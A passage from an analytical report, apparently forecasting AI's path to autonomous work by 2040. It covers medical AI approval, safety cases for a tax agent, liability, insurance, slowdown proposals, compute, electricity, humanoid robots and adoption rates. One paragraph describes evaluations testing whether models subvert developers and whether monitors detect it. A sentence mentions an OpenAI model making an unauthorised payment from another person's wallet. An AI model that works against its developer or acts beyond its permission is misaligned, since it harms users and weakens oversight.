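By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,250 medical devices that use AI, some three quarters of them for radiology. Nearly all went through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale, often without a new trial in patients. The FDA typically decides on these applications in about five months, but often takes around a year when nothing comparable is on the market.

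IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes, is the closest thing to level 2 in this list. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA allowed to give a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image. The company had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics. It caught 87% of the patients who had the disease and correctly cleared 90% of those who did not. The FDA reviewed the application in only three months, but the company was already eight years old, so a faster review would have saved little of that time.

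The FDA accepted the system even though it misses about one patient in eight, and its 87% is below the targets of 99% and 99.9% discussed earlier. Many people with diabetes never get the test, and a doctor sees anyone whose result is positive. So where the alternative is no service, level 2 may need less reliability than an engineer would like.

Each FDA authorisation covers a stated "intended use", which is a problem for a model that people can ask anything. By the end of 2025 the FDA had cleared no general-purpose language model to diagnose or treat patients. A company can build a narrow product on such a model and submit that instead. Software that only advises a doctor can avoid review if the doctor can check the basis for the advice and the software does not analyse medical images. In US medicine, a product can therefore often reach level 1 without FDA review, but the FDA regulates products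 that work without a doctor.

Updates are the other difficulty. Under a December 2022 law, a company can submit a plan for future changes along with its device application. The plan describes each change, how the company will test it and what could go wrong. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This works well for retraining a scanner program on images from a new machine, but much less well for replacing a general model with its successor, because nobody can list in advance everything that will be different.

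US states can sometimes move faster. In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor's signature. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Even if all 250 are right, that only shows an error rate below about 1.2%, so Utah is relying heavily on a doctor's original prescription.

### A safety case for an agent that files tax returns

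Engineers in several dangerous industries must make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required one for every offshore oil platform after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Developers could use the same method for an AI accountant.

Suppose a firm wants an agent to file sales-tax returns for small shops, with nobody reading them first. Its top claim is that the agent makes at most one serious error in 100,000 returns and that no error costs a client more than $20,000. Five smaller claims support it:

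| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives only the kind of return it was tested on | A filter in ordinary code sends shops with foreign sales to a person | A shop starts selling abroad and tells nobody |
| It rarely gets these returns wrong | Accountants marked 300,000 test returns and found no serious error | The test receipts were tidier than real ones |
| Another check catches some of the remaining errors | A program compares each return with the bank statement | Cash sales never reach the bank |
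| No single error is very expensive | The bank limits payments, and the firm can correct a return later | Penalties grow for years before anyone notices |
| The evidence stays valid | The firm keeps the same model, and accountants check a random sample of real returns | The tax law changes, or the developer retires the model |

The argument is the reasoning that links these claims. If the first two hold, the error rate is within the target. The bank comparison adds a margin for mistakes in marking, the payment limit caps the damage, and the last claim keeps the case up to date. An assessor looks for flaws in each step. Here the second claim looks weakest, because it depends on how realistic the test receipts were.

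If the same agent can do any office work a client asks for, the filter no longer excludes any jobs, and nobody can say what a representative test would contain. A bank statement doesn't help check a dismissal letter, and a payment limit doesn't cap the cost of bad legal advice. A serious error in a lease is also very different from one in a payroll, so the top claim becomes vague.

Developers can still make some claims about a model as a whole. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that it has not happened during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A developer could establish these claims once per model, and every customer could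 rely on them. The tax case would still be necessary, because a model that never works against its developer can still misread a receipt.

A general system will therefore probably need one case for the model and another for each important use. Level 2 would then be reached one job at a time, starting with narrow, easily checked work, even if a single model can do every job.

### Who pays when an agent errs

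At present, when an AI agent's mistake causes a loss, the business using the agent usually pays. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An accountancy firm whose agent filed an incorrect tax return would be in much the same position. It could try to recover the money from the AI developer, but software contracts commonly cap such claims at about a year's fees.

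The law is shifting some of the cost towards developers. Under an EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove negligence. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not a purely financial loss such as a tax penalty. In the United States, Amodei wants ordinary liability to continue alongside any new AI law, so that companies pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The SAFE AI Act goes further for unintended actions, such as the payment an OpenAI model made from somebody else's wallet.

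Whoever is liable will want insurance. If a serious error costs $20,000 on average, an agent that makes one such error per 100,000 tasks creates an expected loss of 20 cents per task. The expected loss rises to $20 per task at one error per 1,000 tasks, and to $200 at one per 100, which is more than many of the tasks are worth. An insurer has to know roughly how often an agent makes serious errors, and few firms have the records to show this.

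Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of business policy, including the professional liability cover that accountants buy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Others now sell cover for AI. Since 2025 the start-up Armilla has offered policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, and the maker of IDx-DR accepted liability for its system's diagnoses and also bought insurance.

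Insurers worry most about correlated failure. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one mistake by an AI provider that causes thousands of losses at once. If an update caused an AI system to apply a new tax rule incorrectly, and a million clients filed wrong returns and lost $20,000 each, the total loss would be $20 billion. Insurers can cap their total payouts, and firms can spread their work over several developers, though spreading it helps less if rival models make the same mistakes. Governments may have to provide a backstop for the largest losses, as the United States does for nuclear accidents.

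### Whether rules delay use or make it possible

Critics of approval rules can point to the harm caused by delay. While a better cancer detector is under review, radiologists miss cancers that it would have found. Approval rules also favour old products over new ones, because a company with an approved model has to pay for another approval to replace it. The EU created uncertainty even before its rules applied, because it set a date for the duties without having the standards ready.

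IDx-DR is evidence that regulatory approval can help AI come into use. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, set a national payment rate for this kind of eye test from 2022. It is unlikely to have paid for diagnoses by a machine that no regulator had examined. A clinic cannot check an AI supplier's statistics by itself, and an authorisation saves thousands of clinics from each having to try. The collapse of Cruise's robotaxi business also supports the case for approval, since a good process might have found the problem before the accident, with less damage to public confidence.

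Both views are partly right, and how far each applies depends on what evidence buyers would demand without a law. If a hospital would insist on a trial before trusting an AI to read scans alone, a law requiring the trial adds little delay beyond the wait for the regulator. The law adds the full length of the trial if buyers would have accepted weaker evidence. In medicine and insurance, approval probably speeds up level 2 over a decade or more. For a small firm's bookkeeping, where mistakes cost little and can mostly be reversed, compulsory approval would mainly slow things down.

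### Slowing AI down on purpose

Some proposals are meant to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

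The November essay proposes that after training a much stronger model, a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and that a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei also wants compulsory risk assessments and outside tests, evaluators inside every frontier company, and the power to block training or release when safety has not kept pace with capability. Anthropic has started with a self-imposed 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

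Two groups have estimated the effects using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, finds that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and the 14-day wait by about four weeks. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on the same model of progress and so share its mistakes, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. But the mechanism is simple, and it is hard to see how a three-month wait could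 delay progress by several years.

Lifland wants a much longer slowdown, starting with a pause on AI research and an attempt to negotiate a deal with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the present race to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is not enough. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. The disagreement is largely about how long safety research will take. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he sees no safe route without a deal with China.

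In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. A ban on superintelligence alone need not cover AGI as defined here, which only has to match a skilled worker. But the bill also covers "precursor" traits, which critics say some existing systems have.

The table gives rough estimates of how far each measure would move the date of level 2. Only the first three rows are based on Lifland's modelling, and those estimates assume that the measure doesn't change how long any later step takes.

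| Measure | Likely delay to level 2 |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | A few days |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for research | About a month |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 4 to 5 months |
| Government approval before each release | 3 to 12 months |
| EU high-risk duties, for the uses they cover | Up to 2 years |
| Medical approval, including trials | 1 to 6 years for each use |
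| Five-year pause on stronger models | 3 to 5 years |
| Lasting international ban on AGI | Past 2040 |

Requiring approval before release would delay customers' access to each model, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next. If every review took six months, customers would always have a model six months behind the newest. The delay would be longer if the regulator also stopped companies from using unapproved models for their own research.

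The table omits the power to block models that fall behind on safety because a block has no fixed length. A cautious regulator could use this power to impose a pause. Lifland supports giving it to governments but thinks disputes over its use are unavoidable because no one can yet prove much about the risks.

If nothing else changed, a five-year pause beginning in 2027 would delay 99% reliability on a day's software work from 2028–2032 to 2033–2037, still before the 2040 deadline. For office work that a person has to judge, the range would move from 2036–2039 to 2041–2044, after the deadline. Some of the lost time could be recovered, because standards bodies could finish their work and accountants could test existing models without a better one making their results obsolete every few months.

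## Chips, electricity and robots: what must be built

Even after regulators and insurers accept an AI accountant, it will need millions of chips to serve millions of firms. Shortages of chips, electricity and money will probably limit the use of AI agents until about 2030, but on present trends there will be enough of all three for AI to do most of the world's office work well before 2040. Robots, which only level 3 requires, are much further behind. Putting a hundred million of them to work by 2040 would require faster growth than cars, electric cars or smartphones achieved over comparable periods.

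### How many AI workers the world's chips can run

The number of AI workers that can run at once is

N = C × u / c

C is the installed computing power in operations per second, u is the share of it that does useful work for customers, and c is the operations per second that one AI worker needs.

The usual unit for C is Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were running. The total had roughly tripled in a year. If it grew nearly as fast in 2026, about 45 million are running now.

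The share u has two parts. The first is the share of chips that companies use to run models for users, called inference, rather than to train them. At OpenAI, this was about 44% in 2025. The second is the share of their top speed that these chips reach, which is only about 5 to 30% because they spend most of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory.

The quantity c is the computation per token times the number of tokens a task needs. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word. A model does about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do work that takes a person an hour.

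| | Few workers | Middle | Many workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running, in H100s | 45 million | 45 million | 45 million |
| Share used for inference | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of top speed reached | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Operations per token | 600 billion | 300 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens per hour of human work | 1 million | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| AI workers running at once | 11 million | 86 million | 3.9 billion |
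| People who would work the same hours | 32 million | 260 million | 12 billion |

The last row is three times the one above it because chips work around the clock and people work eight hours a day. The world has roughly a billion office workers, so today's chips could do the work of anywhere from 3% of them to twelve times that many people. The outer columns are unlikely because every estimate would have to be off in the same direction. The middle column's assumptions reproduce Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, which was 7 million workers on 480,000 H100s. The 90% interval for that estimate ran from 400,000 to about 300 million workers.

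Other methods give very different totals. Some older estimates divide computing power by that of a human brain, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would mean OpenAI's chips could support only about 100,000 workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, although it assumes 360,000 tokens an hour, close to the middle column. One of its methods divides the AI industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the price of those tokens. This counts the AI workers customers already pay for, which can be far fewer than the chips could run.

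Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, base their estimate on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that limits how many AI chips companies can make. If the chips made from 2025 through 2027 ran only the best current agents, they would supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the figure is 8 billion. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a single leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. Running nonstop, these copies would supply about as much working time as 200 million full-time employees.

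These figures all measure working time on tasks that AI can do, but many jobs also include tasks that it can't. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's work. According to *Our latest work*, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### What an hour of AI work costs

At $10 per million tokens, GPT-5 did an hour's software work for $1 to $10, while a human engineer would have cost $50 to $100. Even $10 is less than half of the $25 an hour that a well-known 2023 estimate set as the threshold for AI to transform the economy.

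A separate calculation from Li and Bye's figures gives a similar answer. They calculate that if a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that all the hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at once. If the lower revenue goes with the smaller number of agents, and the higher revenue with the larger, an agent's running time sells for about $18 to $45 an hour. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would then do an hour's worth of human work for roughly $5 to $11.

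Making agents' work more reliable raises its cost. If a firm has three agents do each job and a fourth check the results, all at the same price, it pays for four agents instead of one. If a person paid $50 an hour also spends one hour reviewing each eight-hour task, that adds $6.25 to the cost of each hour of work.

| Cost per human-equivalent hour | Cheap task | Middle | Expensive task |
|---|---|---|---|
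| One attempt | $1 | $5 | $10 |
| Three attempts and an AI checker | $4 | $20 | $40 |
| The same, with human review | $10 | $26 | $46 |

If tokens cost a tenth as much, the figures in the bottom row would be roughly $7, $8 and $10, mostly to pay the reviewer. Cheaper computing therefore makes votes and AI checks affordable but does little to reduce the cost of human review, which only level 2 removes.

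Errors also cost money. If one in 100 day-long tasks contains a $20,000 mistake, the expected loss is $25 an hour, which uses up the whole threshold even if the tokens cost nothing.

Token prices have fallen fast. In a September 2026 report for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a given level of performance had dropped by 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Their five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate may not hold for bookkeeping. An earlier Epoch AI summary gives a range of ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

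Better hardware explains little of this. AI chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, which leaves a factor of ten to be explained by smaller models, better software and competition between sellers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent gains in ability. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better algorithms.

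But a customer who wants the most reliable agent will save less. The thirteenfold fall applies to work that an older model could already do, and a firm that needs 99.9% reliability will usually have to buy the newest model and run it for longer.

### Chips and memory

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total installed computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives a lower figure, 2.5-fold a year since 2024, because it measures the computing power sold each quarter. The total will eventually grow no faster than sales, so the lower figure is the better guide to the next few years.

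Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* explains that memory and the links between chips matter as much as the speed of the chips. An agent working through a long task has to keep rereading what it has already done, and newer machines move this data much faster.

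Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and the price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026. Memory makers can expand, but a new factory takes years to build, so this shortage could easily last until 2028 or 2029.

The chip shortage seems unlikely to last until 2040. If every task needs four agents, as in the cost table, today's chips would replace the hours of 65 million office workers in the middle case and 8 million in the low case. With growth of 2.6-fold a year, the middle case reaches a billion workers in late 2029. Even in the low case, with growth slowing to 1.5-fold a year after 2028 and no improvement in the models' efficiency, there would be enough chips to replace the hours of a billion workers by early 2036.

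### Electricity

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts (GW) in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of OpenAI's data centres, the best-documented part of this, rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, roughly tripling each year. If the whole industry grew at that rate, it would need more than 800 GW by the end of 2029. Average demand in the United States is under 500 GW, so that pace cannot continue to the end of the decade.

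Computing power can still grow faster than electricity use. OpenAI's fleet needed about 1.9 kilowatts for the equivalent of one H100 in 2023 and 1.1 kilowatts in 2025, a fall of roughly 24% a year. At the 2025 figure, replacing one human worker in the middle case takes about 80 watts, or 310 watts with three attempts and a checker. At the higher figure, replacing a billion workers would take 310 GW with today's chips, or 135 GW with 2029 chips if the improvement continues.

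The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI*, published in April 2025, projected that the world's data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of all electricity. That is an average of 108 GW for everything data centres do, including video and banking. So electricity could well stop AI from doing all the world's office work in 2030. For 2035 the agency projected about 1,200 terawatt-hours, or 137 GW, and 1,700 terawatt-hours in its high case. These are projections of what people will build, and a rich enough industry could build more.

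In the low case, each worker needs 2.5 kilowatts today, so a billion workers would take 2,500 GW, around 70% of the electricity the world now generates. If the power needed per worker fell by 24% a year for nine more years, the total would drop to about 210 GW, slightly more than the agency's high case for all data centres in 2035. If neither the chips nor the models became more efficient, electricity would be a real limit throughout the 2030s. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a new benchmark that measures how many agents a system can run per megawatt, which should make progress easier to track.

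For now, the delay is mostly in connecting to the grid. In the United States, the typical power plant that opened in 2023 had requested its connection about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The utility that serves northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, warned in 2024 that large new data centres might wait up to seven years to be connected. The International Energy Agency says that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in rich countries, and that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data-centre projects.

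Companies with enough money can avoid some of the queue. Elon Musk's xAI got its first Colossus data centre in Memphis running in 122 days, partly by bringing in its own gas turbines. Turbine makers now have years of orders to fill, so not every company can do the same. But even a seven-year wait that starts today would end in 2033, before the 2040 deadline. A large country can also build at the necessary scale if it wants to. China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, though much of it was solar panels, which on average produce well below their maximum.

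### Who pays for it

The Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, needs 1.1 GW of electricity and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. In August 2024, the largest site that Epoch AI had recorded was about a ninth of that size.

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of everything the world produces. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world's total triples, partly by taking a larger share of that total. Epoch AI points out that this can't continue, because if the two leading companies start with a fifth of the world's chips and keep growing a third faster than the total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its spending every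 year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual doubling would bring spending to $16 trillion in 2031 and $32 trillion in 2032, which is more than the world now invests in everything, including houses and roads.

So the growth of spending must slow by about 2031 unless AI has made the world much richer by then. But Epoch AI notes that the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, and each year's chips would be better than the last.

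Much of the building depends on income that companies do not yet have. Anthropic, for example, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2026 securities filing, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. Its record initial public offering that month raised about $81 billion, enough to cover 9% of the commitments.

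The commitments look less reckless given Anthropic's growth. Its revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. If revenue only doubled each year from now on, it would total about $950 billion over three years, although Anthropic would also have to pay salaries and all its other costs. Li and Bye see the same gamble across the industry. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, far below the $2.6 trillion or more implied by their hardware estimate.

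A crash would do the most damage if it came before agents were reliable enough to earn that money. When telecoms companies went bankrupt after 2001, their cables stayed in the ground and later firms used them cheaply. Chips wear out or become obsolete within perhaps five to seven years, so much less equipment would still be useful after a long slump. Money is therefore the limit most likely to matter in the 2030s as well as the 2020s. But a slump that began in 2028 and lasted five years would still leave seven years to recover before 2040.

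### A conflict over Taiwan

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and its largest chipmaker, TSMC, earns 70% of the worldwide revenue from making chips for other companies. Epoch AI finds that TSMC's factories in Taiwan handle nearly all the leading-edge wafers for AI. These factories also depend on imported fuel. When war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, electricity costs rose across much of Asia and Europe.

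*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that in a shooting war, one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry. China would gain little by capturing the factories, because much of TSMC's advantage comes from what a small number of engineers know. On this view, everyone would lose Taiwan's output, and China's own chipmaking would suffer less from the war. An October 2026 report from Epoch AI, however, estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip shortage as America's, because so many Chinese industries build chips into their products.

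Chips already in data centres outside the war zone would keep working, so the amount of AI work available would depend heavily on when deliveries stopped. If they stopped now, the world would have the hours of 65 million AI workers in the middle case, assuming four agents per task. If they stopped at the end of 2028, after two more years of 2.6-fold annual growth, it would have about 440 million. Better software would raise both numbers.

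Replacing the factories would be slow. TSMC took nearly four years after breaking ground to reach volume production at its first advanced plant in Arizona, even with experienced engineers from Taiwan and no war. A conflict before 2030 could plausibly delay the large-scale use of agents by five years or more, and would also slow training. That might delay AI for office work that people have to judge until after 2040, since it would be ready only shortly before then even without a war. Software agents would probably still be ready by 2040. If the conflict came in the mid-2030s, far more chips would already be installed, and other countries would perhaps have additional advanced factories.

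### Robots in real workplaces

Level 3 also needs machines that can work in ordinary warehouses, kitchens and building sites. Conventional robot arms already do a lot of factory work, but they mostly repeat fixed movements in places that engineers have arranged around them. About 4.7 million were in use in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Many companies are building humanoid robots for ordinary workplaces because those places were designed for people.

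The American company Figure has published one of the more detailed records of robots at work. Its robots worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months of 2025, putting sheet-metal parts in place for welding. They ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts. Figure's target was to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift, with no human interventions.

Those two targets are further apart than they look. At an average of 72 parts an hour, a robot that is right 99% of the time misplaces a part about every 80 minutes, or about seven times in a ten-hour shift. To have an even chance of finishing a shift without a mistake, it needs a success rate of about 99.9% on each part. As in other long tasks, small error rates add up, but here a dropped door panel can stop a production line.

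Other reports are also mixed. In November 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence described robots that made coffee for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its humanoids were 30 to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain jobs such as stacking boxes. These are the makers' own figures for tasks they chose, so performance in an ordinary warehouse is probably worse, though it may have improved considerably in the year since.

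Price is a smaller obstacle. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree offered a small humanoid for $5,900, and 1X, a Norwegian-American company, began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot. Machines strong enough for factory work cost more. A robot that cost $30,000 and worked 4,000 hours a year for five years would cost $1.50 an hour, before repairs and electricity. At 40% of a person's pace, it would need 2.5 hours, or $3.75, to do what a person does in one hour. If it got stuck every hour or two, the worker who had to help it could easily cost more than the robot.

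### A hundred million robots by 2040

The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025, while IDC counted about 18,000. A third firm, TrendForce, forecast more than 50,000 for 2026. Many of these robots go to laboratories, exhibitions and rental companies, so the number doing paid work is smaller.

Robot output would have to grow by about 70% a year from 15,000 in 2025 for the total made to reach a hundred million by the end of 2040. Factories would make around 41 million robots in 2040 alone, nearly half the number of motor vehicles the world makes now. Starting from 50,000 in 2026 reduces the required growth to about 60% a year. The table shows how many robots would be made if output grew from 15,000 at the same pace as it did for some earlier products.

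| Product | Growth in output or sales | Average yearly growth | Robots by 2040 at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones worldwide, 2007–2015 | 120 million to 1.4 billion | 36% | 6 million |
| Cars made in the US, 1900–1915 | 4,200 to 900,000 | 43% | 11 million |
| Electric cars worldwide, 2011–2024 | 50,000 to 17 million | 57% | 36 million |
| Humanoid robots, as needed | 15,000 to 41 million | 70% | 100 million |

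Smartphones are the least useful comparison because they were already selling in large numbers by 2007. Electric cars are probably the best, since they too are complicated machines that started from a small base. They also had subsidies and existing factories and customers.

People who expect much faster growth have some good arguments. Forty-one million robots at 60 kilograms each would weigh about 2.5 million tonnes, under 2% of the weight of the cars made in a year, and they use motors, batteries and cameras that other industries already produce. Governments can also increase production very quickly in an emergency. American aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1939 to 96,000 in 1944, growth of about 75% a year, as car factories switched to making planes.

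Robots might also build robots. Factories normally grow only as fast as owners can find and train workers, and capable robots would remove that limit. AI engineers could design the production lines. If output doubled every year, the total number of robots would pass a hundred million in 2037.

The sceptics' best evidence is the record so far. Installations of industrial robots have stayed at around 540,000 a year since 2021, even though those machines are proven and manufacturers complain of labour shortages. Tesla planned to build about 5,000 of its Optimus robots in 2025 and fell well short. The motors in a humanoid's dozens of precise joints need rare-earth magnets. China makes about 90% of the world's supply, and showed in 2025 that it could delay exports of the kinds these motors use. New mines take even longer than power lines, on average more than 15 years from discovery to production.

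Robots that build robots would do little to shorten those delays until they could also do most of the mining, refining and precision machining. Wartime aircraft production is also a weaker precedent than it seems, because the boom lasted five years and had one buyer who would take every plane. Robot makers have to persuade millions of separate firms, few of which will order a thousand machines that need help every hour.

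The growth rate therefore depends mostly on when robots become reliable. If they can work whole shifts without help by about 2030, manufacturers will have a decade in which every robot pays for itself quickly, and a hundred million robots by 2040 is possible. If that takes until 2035, manufacturers would have to raise output within five years to levels that electric car makers took well over a decade to reach. Tens of millions by 2040 looks more likely.

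Even a hundred million humanoid robots would be only a modest start on level 3. Working two shifts a day at a person's pace, they would replace the hours of about 200 million people, while roughly 2.6 billion people work outside offices. Driverless lorries, automated warehouses and farm machines would add to that. But to reach level 3 in physical work by 2040, AI would have to do far more through these specialised machines, or through robots that each do several times as much work as a person.

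## How quickly organisations put a new technology to work

A firm that can afford a capable agent still has to find work for it, connect it to its files and decide who answers for the results. At the rate electric motors and home computers spread, a technology takes about thirty years to go from 10% of users to 90%. AI is spreading through firms about three times as fast, though most of them use it lightly and check its output. If 10% of firms let agents work unsupervised by 2030, and such use then spreads at AI's current rate, 90% will do so around 2040. If it takes until 2035 to reach 10%, only about half of firms will do so by 2040.

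### From a model's release to reorganised work

People use "adoption" for at least four events: a developer releases a model, a person tries it, a firm starts using it regularly, and the firm reorganises its work around it. At an accountancy practice, the first and last could easily be five years apart. An accountant can try a new model on the evening of its release. The practice may then take a year to buy licences and agree which client data staff may put into the model. The practice has reorganised its work only when agents close the books, trainees no longer learn the trade by typing in invoices, and the partners have stopped charging by the hour.

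Adoption figures for AI get smaller as they move from general use to use at work and then to use by firms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in the United States about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work, while about 18% of firms used AI. No official survey counts the firms that have reorganised to use AI. The nearest measure is probably the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, which economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put at 5.7% in August 2025.

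Some of the gap between workers and firms exists because large firms use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms had 32% of all employees. The remaining gap, between 32% and 41%, probably includes people who use AI at work although their employer has made no decision about it.

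### The adoption curve

The simplest model of adoption assumes that people take up a technology after meeting others who use it. If x is the share of people who use it, meetings between users and non-users are proportional to x(1 − x), so

dx/dt = r x (1 − x)

The solution is the logistic curve:

x(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here m is the date at which half of people use the technology, and r is the growth constant. Growth is slow at the start, when there are few users to copy, and at the end, when few people are left to persuade. The odds of use, x/(1 − x), grow by the same percentage every year.

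Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, from 1/9 to 9, so r times the number of years must equal ln 81, or about 4.39. For this to happen between 2030 and 2040, r must be about 0.44, which means the odds must rise by 55% every year.

| Technology in the United States | Share of users | Growth constant per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of factory power | 5% in 1900, 50% in 1920 | 0.15 | 30 |
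| Electric lighting in homes | 3% in 1900, 68% in 1930 | 0.14 | 31 |
| Computers in homes | 8% in 1984, 51% in 2000 | 0.15 | 29 |
| Smartphones among adults | 35% in 2011, 77% in 2016 | 0.33 | 13 |
| Needed for 2030–2040 | 10% in 2030, 90% in 2040 | 0.44 | 10 |

The motor figures are from You On AI's *The Electric Motor Transition*, and the 3% figure for lighting is from Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The other figures are from the Census Bureau and Pew Research Center. Smartphones spread fastest, probably because people could buy one without asking permission or rebuilding anything, but even their rate would be too slow.

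The curve describes adoption but doesn't explain it. It assumes that r stays constant and that everyone eventually adopts, and a fall in price or a new law can make either assumption false.

### Why factories took forty years to profit from electricity

The first central power station opened in 1881, but American factories did not see most of the benefit of electric power until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained this delay in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), published while economists were asking why computers had not made firms more productive.

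In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners crowded their machines near the engine, often on several floors. When electricity arrived, they replaced the engine with a large motor. According to History News Network, productivity barely improved because the rest of the factory stayed the same.

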